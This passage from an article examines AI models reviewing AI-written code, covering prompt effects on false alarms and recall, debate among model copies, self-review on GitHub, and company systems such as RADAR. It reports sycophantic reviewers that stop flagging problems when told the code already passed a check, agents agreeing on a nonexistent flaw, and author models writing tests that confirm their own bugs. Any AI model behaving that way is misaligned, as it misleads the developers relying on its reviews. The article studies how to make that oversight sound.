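With the adversarial prompt, the reviewer flags 34 more faulty changes but also 34 more sound ones. It is no better at telling them apart, and could have got the same result with the neutral prompt by also reporting its weaker suspicions. The third prompt does make it better at telling them apart. A reviewer may understand the difference between "€50 or more" and "more than €50" but not think to try an order of exactly €50. An experiment that reported only recall would make the adversarial prompt look like the best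 of the three.

### Correct code that reviewers reject

A good test would therefore count both the buggy programs a reviewer catches and the correct ones it rejects. Jin and Chen (2026) counted both for three prompts in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They took more than 700 short programming tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each task. Five models read the requirement and one program, then judged whether the program was correct without running it.

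The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for a brief explanation. The fullest prompt asked the model to explain any fault and supply a corrected program if its answer was no. These are the results for MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks:

| Model | Correct programs rejected: yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted: yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
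|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 3.7% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% |

No prompt told the models to assume a bug, but asking for a fix made all five reject more correct programs than the shortest prompt did. GPT-4o changed most. With the fullest prompt, it caught almost all of the 19 buggy programs it had accepted with the shortest, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, or 14 more for each additional buggy program it caught. On HumanEval, the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 26.2% to 73.2%.

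For Claude Sonnet 4.5, d′ on MBPP was about 1.3 with both the shortest and the fullest prompt, so the longer prompt only changed the model's threshold for rejecting a program. Adding only a request for an explanation had no consistent effect across models, and Mistral's model rejected fewer correct programs when asked for one.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections. In 48%, the model reported a general logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it. In another 14%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the task. Even when GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation matched the recorded type of bug only 59% of the time. A developer who followed a mismatched explanation might fix the wrong thing.

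A prompt's wording can also make a reviewer more lenient. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) asked two models to look for code smells, which are signs of poor design. Changing only the wording of the prompt reversed 40% to 72% of their decisions. When the prompt claimed that the code had already passed an automated check, the models almost stopped detecting smells.

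### Rules, roles and narrow passes

A specific instruction can work much better than a general one. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) tested six models on 770 real Linux kernel bugs, using the code from before and after each fix. When asked in general terms whether the code had bugs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 flagged 82% of the buggy versions and about 59% of the fixed ones. When given a rule based on the fix for a similar bug, such as which function must release memory that another function has reserved, it flagged 89% of the buggy versions and only about 8% of the fixed ones. This raised d′ from about 0.7 to 2.6. Precision and recall rose for all six models.

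However, the rule named the exact mistake to look for, and may have included information about the kernel that the model lacked. A reviewer of a new change rarely has such a precise hint. A team can still write rules based on its own past bugs, which is probably a better use of the prompt than a general instruction to be suspicious.

*MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) gave its reviewers roles, which are less specific than rules. Four agents searched for security holes, one each for security, correctness, performance and style, and the system flagged a program if the security or correctness agent objected. It flagged 82.7% of 100 vulnerable Python samples, but also 85.0% of 102 samples in which developers had fixed the hole. A stricter voting rule lowered these rates to 37.7% and 35.3%. d′ is close to zero under both rules, so the choice of rule changed how many samples the system flagged but not how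 well it distinguished vulnerable samples from fixed ones. The test was hard because the two versions of a program sometimes differed by a single check.

Song had three models from different families audit two C libraries in the roles of attacker, defender and architect. Findings from the same model in different roles had an average Jaccard overlap of 23%, compared with 15% for different models in the same role. Changing the role therefore changed the findings, but less than changing the model did. However, nobody checked whether the findings were real defects, and false alarms also lower the overlap.

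The strongest evidence that attention matters comes from having a model review a project in small parts. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months, then had models search the earlier code for bugs. GPT-5.6 Luna found 0.9% of the collected bugs when it audited each project in one session. It found 5.8% when the researchers split the work into 740 passes over small groups of files, and 7.6% when they also supplied more context and detailed instructions.

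Precision fell from 32.3% to 7.0%, but Paina and colleagues counted a finding as correct only if the maintainers had fixed that bug, so the drop doesn't mean that most of the new findings were false alarms. A panel of models examined a sample of findings from nine models that didn't match a maintainers' fix and confirmed 84% as real bugs. A human check mostly agreed with the panel. The same model could evidently detect many more bugs than it reported in a single session.

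The models also searched for some kinds of problems more than others. Missing support for a kind of input the program should accept made up 18% of the maintainers' fixes but only 8% of the models' findings. A team could give the reviewer a checklist that covers these omissions.

### Debate between copies and between different models

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as author, reviewer and critic, so all three shared the same weights. The author solved 77% of 105 programming-contest problems alone, 77% with a reviewer in a separate call, and 75% with two independent reviewers. The author solved 87% when a critic challenged the reviewer's comments before the author made any edits.

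Copies of one model can therefore correct some of its mistakes, but the critic may not explain all of the improvement. The author had more attempts at each problem with the critic, because it could keep editing its program until a review found no faults. It edited only once when it had one or two independent reviewers.

The same design did worst when Qiu and Gill compared its comments on 100 real pull requests with those of human reviewers, with an F1 of 0.457 against 0.495 for a single reviewer. In one case, the critic endorsed the reviewer's weak suspicions and added another of its own. In a different case, the critic reported a real bug but backed down when the reviewer confidently disagreed without citing any code.

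Qiu and Gill then required the critic to separate objections backed by specific code from general concerns, and the reviewer to cite code when settling a concern. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they tested. They wrote these rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on new pull requests. The result still suggests that asking for evidence helps more than asking for disagreement.

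Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tried to improve a debate by rewriting its prompts. Three copies of GPT-5.5, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judged whether a text supported a claim. Of 120 test claims, the panel got 49 wrong with every set of prompts, the original and all seven alternatives. The best alternative corrected seven answers, all on claims where the panel had previously declined to decide. The new wording made the panel more likely to commit to an answer but gave it no new evidence.

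Ji's results also offer some support for adversarial roles. The advocate's errors had a phi correlation of 0.86 with the domain expert's and 0.52 with the skeptic's. Telling a copy to be skeptical made its errors less similar to the advocate's, though still far from independent. These were fact-checking tasks, and the effect may differ for code.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) describes mixing different models as the factor that earlier research most consistently credits for gains from debate. Two newer studies found little benefit. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than the best team of identical models in six of eight comparisons. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that most mixed panels scored between the worst and the best panels of identical models. The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement, because a mixed team can beat the average of the corresponding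 single-model teams and still lose to the best of them. Both newer studies used small models, and neither tested code review.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents, including some dedicated adversarial reviewers, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw that did not exist. According to the paper, a single practical test, rather than better adversarial prompts, exposed its most instructive failure.

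### Training a critic

Training can add knowledge that a prompt cannot. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code, partly using bugs that people had inserted.

Rajan cites results for an older model, GPT-3.5, which show that training can improve a model's ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code. Without special training, GPT-3.5 found 61.1% of the vulnerabilities in a set of Python programs, with a precision of 50.8%. After training on labelled examples, it found 81.3%, with a precision of 63.9%. If half the programs were vulnerable, its false alarm rate fell from about 59% to 46% while its recall rose. Changing only the threshold for flagging code can't raise recall and reduce false alarms at the same time. The training covered only security holes, so it may not have helped with other defects.

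### Reviewing the same work again

Asking for another review also pressures a model to find something new. In Song's same-session experiment, the second pass didn't raise recall, and it averaged 4.4 false alarms per item, barely more than the 4.2 for a single review. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) also tested second reviews in fresh sessions, using the same 30 items. In the main version, the first reviewer asked questions, another session answered them, and a new reviewer then read the item with the questions and answers.

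The extra round raised recall from 53% to 61%, but it also raised false alarms by 62%, from 5.2 to 8.5 per item. Song's later paper says the extra round increased false alarms without improving recall, but the original figures show that recall rose. In one run on a piece of code, the first review found three planted errors. The second added seven findings. One was a planted error, and the other six included style suggestions and unlikely edge cases.

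On average, the second review added about nine false alarms for each new planted error it found. This ratio is probably too high, because the scoring again counted real defects that nobody had planted as false alarms.

Teams can also repeat a review to find more bugs or to discard doubtful findings. Paina and colleagues pooled the findings from five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which raised recall from an average of 15.9% to 26.7%. Keeping only the findings that appeared in all ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna raised precision from 7.0% to 10.5%.

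Repeating the review did little to catch the hardest bugs. If nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna all missed a bug, another model had a 5% chance of finding it, compared with 87% if all nine runs found it. So many of the bugs that a model misses every time are also hard for other vendors' models.

### When more false alarms are worth it

The best defence of adversarial review is that some missed defects are extremely expensive. Rajan argues that a missed security hole can lead to a breach, while a false alarm costs only an engineer's time. Take the three invented prompts from earlier and apply their rates to 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. Each false alarm wastes half an hour:

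| Prompt | Missed defects | False alarms | Total cost if a missed defect costs 1 hour | Total cost if a missed defect costs 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 144 | 122 hours | 2,072 hours |
| Assume a bug | 16 | 450 | 241 hours | 865 hours |
| Check exact limits | 31 | 144 | 103 hours | 1,312 hours |

The adversarial prompt is the worst choice when a missed defect takes one hour to deal with and the best when it takes 40. Compared with the neutral prompt, it prevents 34 misses and adds 306 false alarms, or nine false alarms for each miss prevented. It therefore saves time overall if a missed defect takes more than four and a half hours to deal with. The checklist is better than the neutral prompt however long a missed defect takes, and a team could also lower its threshold.

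The break-even point depends heavily on how often the author model makes mistakes. If p is the share of changes that are faulty, a lower threshold is worthwhile when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − p) × rise in false alarm rate / (p × rise in recall).

If only 1% of changes were faulty, the same adversarial prompt would add 99 false alarms for each miss it prevented, and it would save time only if a missed defect took more than about 50 hours to deal with. A prompt that makes sense for a weak coding agent, or for code that handles payments, may waste time on routine changes by a strong agent.

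This calculation also assumes that people examine the 450th false alarm as carefully as the first. In the example, only 84 of the adversarial reviewer's 534 reports are real, so developers may stop reading the reviewer's reports. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that the software project curl permanently closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security holes, after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

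Filtering the reports before a person sees them can reduce wrong rejections. Jin and Chen ran each program that a model had rejected, together with the model's proposed fix, and overturned the rejection if the original program passed the tests. In a new run on HumanEval, this cut GPT-4o's wrong rejections from 70.7% to 23.2%, while the share of buggy programs it accepted rose only from 0% to 1.8%. But the filter relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, which contained the right answers. A new code change has no such tests, and a filter based on a misreading of the task could discard a correct warning.

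## What public records of AI reviewing AI show

Researchers chose the models and tasks in the experiments so far, but on GitHub developers and vendors choose them, and much of the resulting work is public. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.83 million pull requests that coding agents wrote between January 2024 and April 2026, and found an AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%). The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review.

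### Identifying the author and the reviewer

Some coding agents leave a signature in the pull request. Claude Code, for example, adds a line naming Claude as co-author. Others post from an account that only the vendor controls. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb required one of these two kinds of evidence. They rejected matches based only on the name of the branch (the working copy in which the edits were made), because users can choose any name. They excluded 1.73 million of 4.56 million candidates, nearly all because of this rule.

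The counts are lower bounds because the data exclude private projects and any agent-written change without a signature. Some projects lose the signature when they combine several edits into one at merge. The 8.8% share could be too high or too low, because the method misses both authors and reviewers. It probably misses more authors than reviewers, since the main reviewers post from vendor accounts. If the agent-written changes it misses rarely have an AI review, the true share is below 8.8%.

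The data include only AI reviews, so they don't show whether a person also looked at a change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined human review of agent-written changes on GitHub. The share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. But for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

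### Which products review their own work

The share of same-product review varies enormously between coding agents:

| Product that wrote the change | Reviewed by the same product | Reviewed by another product | Same-product share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 | 95.7% |
| Amazon Q | 535 | 48 | 91.8% |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 | 76.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 | 54.1% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 | 0.5% |
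| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 | 0% |
| Google Jules | 0 | 478 | 0% |

Copilot accounts for 80% of all same-product reviews, so the overall total mostly reflects one vendor's workflow. The differences probably reflect which products offer a built-in reviewer more than what developers think of self-review. Jules, for instance, writes code but posts no reviews in these data.

The most common cross-product pairing is a Codex change reviewed by Copilot, at 38% of all such pairs. Copilot's reviewer uses a mix of models, so an OpenAI model may have written some of these reviews, in which case the change and the review came from the same vendor's models.

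### More comments on a product's own changes

Four products reviewed enough of both kinds of change for a comparison. If they were lenient towards their own work, we might expect fewer comments on it, but three of the four left more:

| Reviewer | Comments per change, other products' work | Comments per change, own product's work | Difference | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 | +58% | 0.15 |
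| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 | +65% | 0.14 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 | +64% | 0.27 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 | −2% | 0.02 |

Cliff's delta measures how far two groups differ as a whole. If one change is picked at random from each group, the delta is the chance that the first has more comments than the second minus the chance that it has fewer. The delta would be 0.15 if a product's own change had more comments in 40% of such pairs, fewer in 25% and the same number in the rest. All four values are small or negligible. The averages differ so much because a minority of same-product changes received very many comments.

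These numbers neither show leniency nor rule it out. Suppose each change written by a reviewer's own product contains four defects, and each change by other products contains two. If the reviewer finds half of the defects in its own product's changes and 70% of those in the others, and posts one comment per defect found, it would average 2.0 comments per change on its own product's work and 1.4 on the rest. It would leave 43% more comments on its own product's changes while missing a larger share of their defects.

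In the trial by Xiang and colleagues, both reviewers read the same drafts, but the two groups on GitHub contain different changes from different projects, which may differ in size and language. CodeRabbit, a product that only reviews code, labelled 49% of its comments on Copilot's changes as potential bugs, compared with 30% on Codex's. That gap could come from the code, the projects or the way CodeRabbit reads each agent's work, and the records don't show how much each contributes. Many comments also aren't about defects. On Claude Code's changes, 35% of CodeRabbit's comments suggested restructuring code that already worked.

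Response times are no more revealing. The median same-product review arrived 4.7 minutes after the pull request opened, compared with 1.2 minutes for the median cross-product review. That gap doesn't suggest that products rush reviews of their own work, but it may only reflect Copilot's speed, since Copilot dominates the same-product group and has a median response time of 17.7 minutes.

### Fresh-context reviewers at a company

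Companies can log steps that GitHub's public records leave out. GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company, runs a reviewer called Kleene inside the developer's coding agent before the pull request is opened. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main agent starts several review subagents without giving them its conversation history.

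The separation is incomplete because the main agent rewrites the subagents' findings and merges duplicates before the developer reads them. If that agent also wrote the code earlier in the session, its conversation still contains its reasons for thinking the code is right. Asada and colleagues did not test whether the rewriting weakens any findings.

Over 65 days, the subagents produced 13,287 possible comments, and Kleene withheld 5,590 of them (42%). Before reporting a finding, a subagent must check it against three questions, including whether the reasons for it would persuade the developer. Because Kleene logs the withheld findings, the company can tell a problem the model never mentioned from one it found and dropped. The logs don't show how many of the withheld findings were right.

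The company also tested whether a model would flag the same issues as its human reviewers. It gave the model the original change without the human's comment and allowed up to three attempts. In 627 of 974 cases (64%), the model never flagged the issue. Most of these comments had already passed a filter for being valuable and general enough to reuse, and many concerned the company's own conventions.

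Missing local knowledge may explain many of the failures. In a small follow-up, Claude Opus 5 fully identified 3 of 10 constructed problems without help, 8 when given the original human comment from an earlier change, and 10 when given a rule based on that comment. The researchers knew the rules when they built the cases, which biases the result in the rules' favour. Still, a model from another vendor would not know the company's conventions either, so a written rule would probably help more than switching vendors.

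### Reverts and incidents at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR, an AI system, has reviewed about 535,000 code changes and merged 332,000, including many that AI agents wrote. Engineers later undid the changes RADAR reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes at Meta, and they caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate.

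Most of that gap could come from how RADAR selects changes. It generally accepts only changes that a separate model scores as low-risk, and its AI reviewer passes anything with a warning sign to a person. Adams and colleagues give an example of how well the risk model can perform, in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then have six times the average incident rate and the rest 0.44 times, a 13-fold difference before any review.

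RADAR's record is good evidence that a company can automate the review of routine changes without many incidents. But Adams and colleagues don't report which models wrote and reviewed the changes, so we can't tell from this record how well an AI reviewer catches mistakes made by its own model family.

### How developers use and judge AI review

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, 82% of whom had used AI for review. Of those who answered questions about ways to improve AI review, 55% had run several passes or several agents on one pull request, or had seen others do so. That answer covers both repeated reviews by one model and reviews by different models, so it doesn't show how developers pair models. Some interviewees said the extra passes or agents sometimes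 caught the same issues. In the survey, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

One interviewee's team wants developers to use the same written instructions for building an app and for reviewing it. This keeps building and reviewing consistent, but a mistake in the instructions would affect both the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it, even if they come from different vendors.

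Practitioners already seem to discount evidence that comes with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For human-written changes, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour and 28.5% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning. They still used tests, and 65% said they run or inspect them to check difficult AI-written logic, compared with 52% for human-written logic. But they were less willing to accept passing tests as sufficient evidence, which fits the experiments in which author models wrote tests that confirmed their own bugs.

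Rahman and colleagues recommend that future evaluations separate the evidence a coding agent produces from evidence that a responsible person or "another sufficiently independent source" has validated. They surveyed people about their own review habits, so the results don't show whether a second AI model would count as sufficiently independent.

### Linking a review to later defects

Neither the GitHub data nor these company reports link the pairing of author and reviewer models to defects found after the merge. Such defects are hard to count even when the pairing is ignored. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used later bug fixes by the same developer in the same project as a proxy. Developers opened a bug fix within seven days of about 45% of their merged changes, and 5.3 percentage points more often if the change was labelled as AI-written. But they also opened a new feature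 4.8 points more often after an AI-written change, and a defect would not cause that. The difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.78), so these developers were probably just busier. The study had no data on which files each change touched, and many of the fixes may have been unrelated to the earlier change.

Reverts are a more direct signal, but *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use them as a main outcome because such signals can also come from redesign or routine maintenance. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) measures later fixes more carefully by collecting possible fixes to merged agent-written changes, checking them with human validation and a language model, and comparing their frequency with a human baseline.

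### A field study that could measure independence

A decisive study would record the exact model and version of both the author and the reviewer, the reviewer's instructions, and what the reviewer could see of the author's conversation. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb recommend that tools publish much of this information. They also propose a benchmark in which the author model, related models and independent models review code with planted defects. That would be quicker, but it wouldn't test reviewers on defects that the author model introduced itself.

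The study would assign a reviewer at random as soon as a pull request opens. If teams chose the reviewer, they might send their riskiest changes to the one they trust most, and that reviewer would appear to miss more defects. As in a controlled trial, both reviewers should review the work of at least two author models.

Researchers should count later defects per change assigned to a reviewer, including changes that never merge. Otherwise, a reviewer that blocks many faulty changes gets no credit for blocking them. A reviewer that blocked everything would get a perfect score, so the study also needs to record false alarms and abandoned changes. It should also log findings that the reviewer withheld, as GA technologies does.

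The study should not rely on a model from the family that wrote the code to find bugs after the merge, because that model may overlook the same bugs as a related reviewer and make the reviewer seem better than it is. Incidents, customer reports and fixes that people have traced to the original change are safer evidence, though they take longer to arrive. The study should also record any human review, because a person who catches what the AI missed can hide a difference between two AI reviewers.

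Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 5% of changes lead to a confirmed defect after review by a related model and 4% after review by another vendor's model. The study would need about 6,700 changes per reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. About 45% of changes are followed by some bug fix within a week, so using that noisier measure would require about 39,000 changes per reviewer, even if the rates still differed by a full point. RADAR has reviewed 25,000 changes in a day, so a company of Meta's size could assign enough changes within a week, but it might wait months for the defects to appear.
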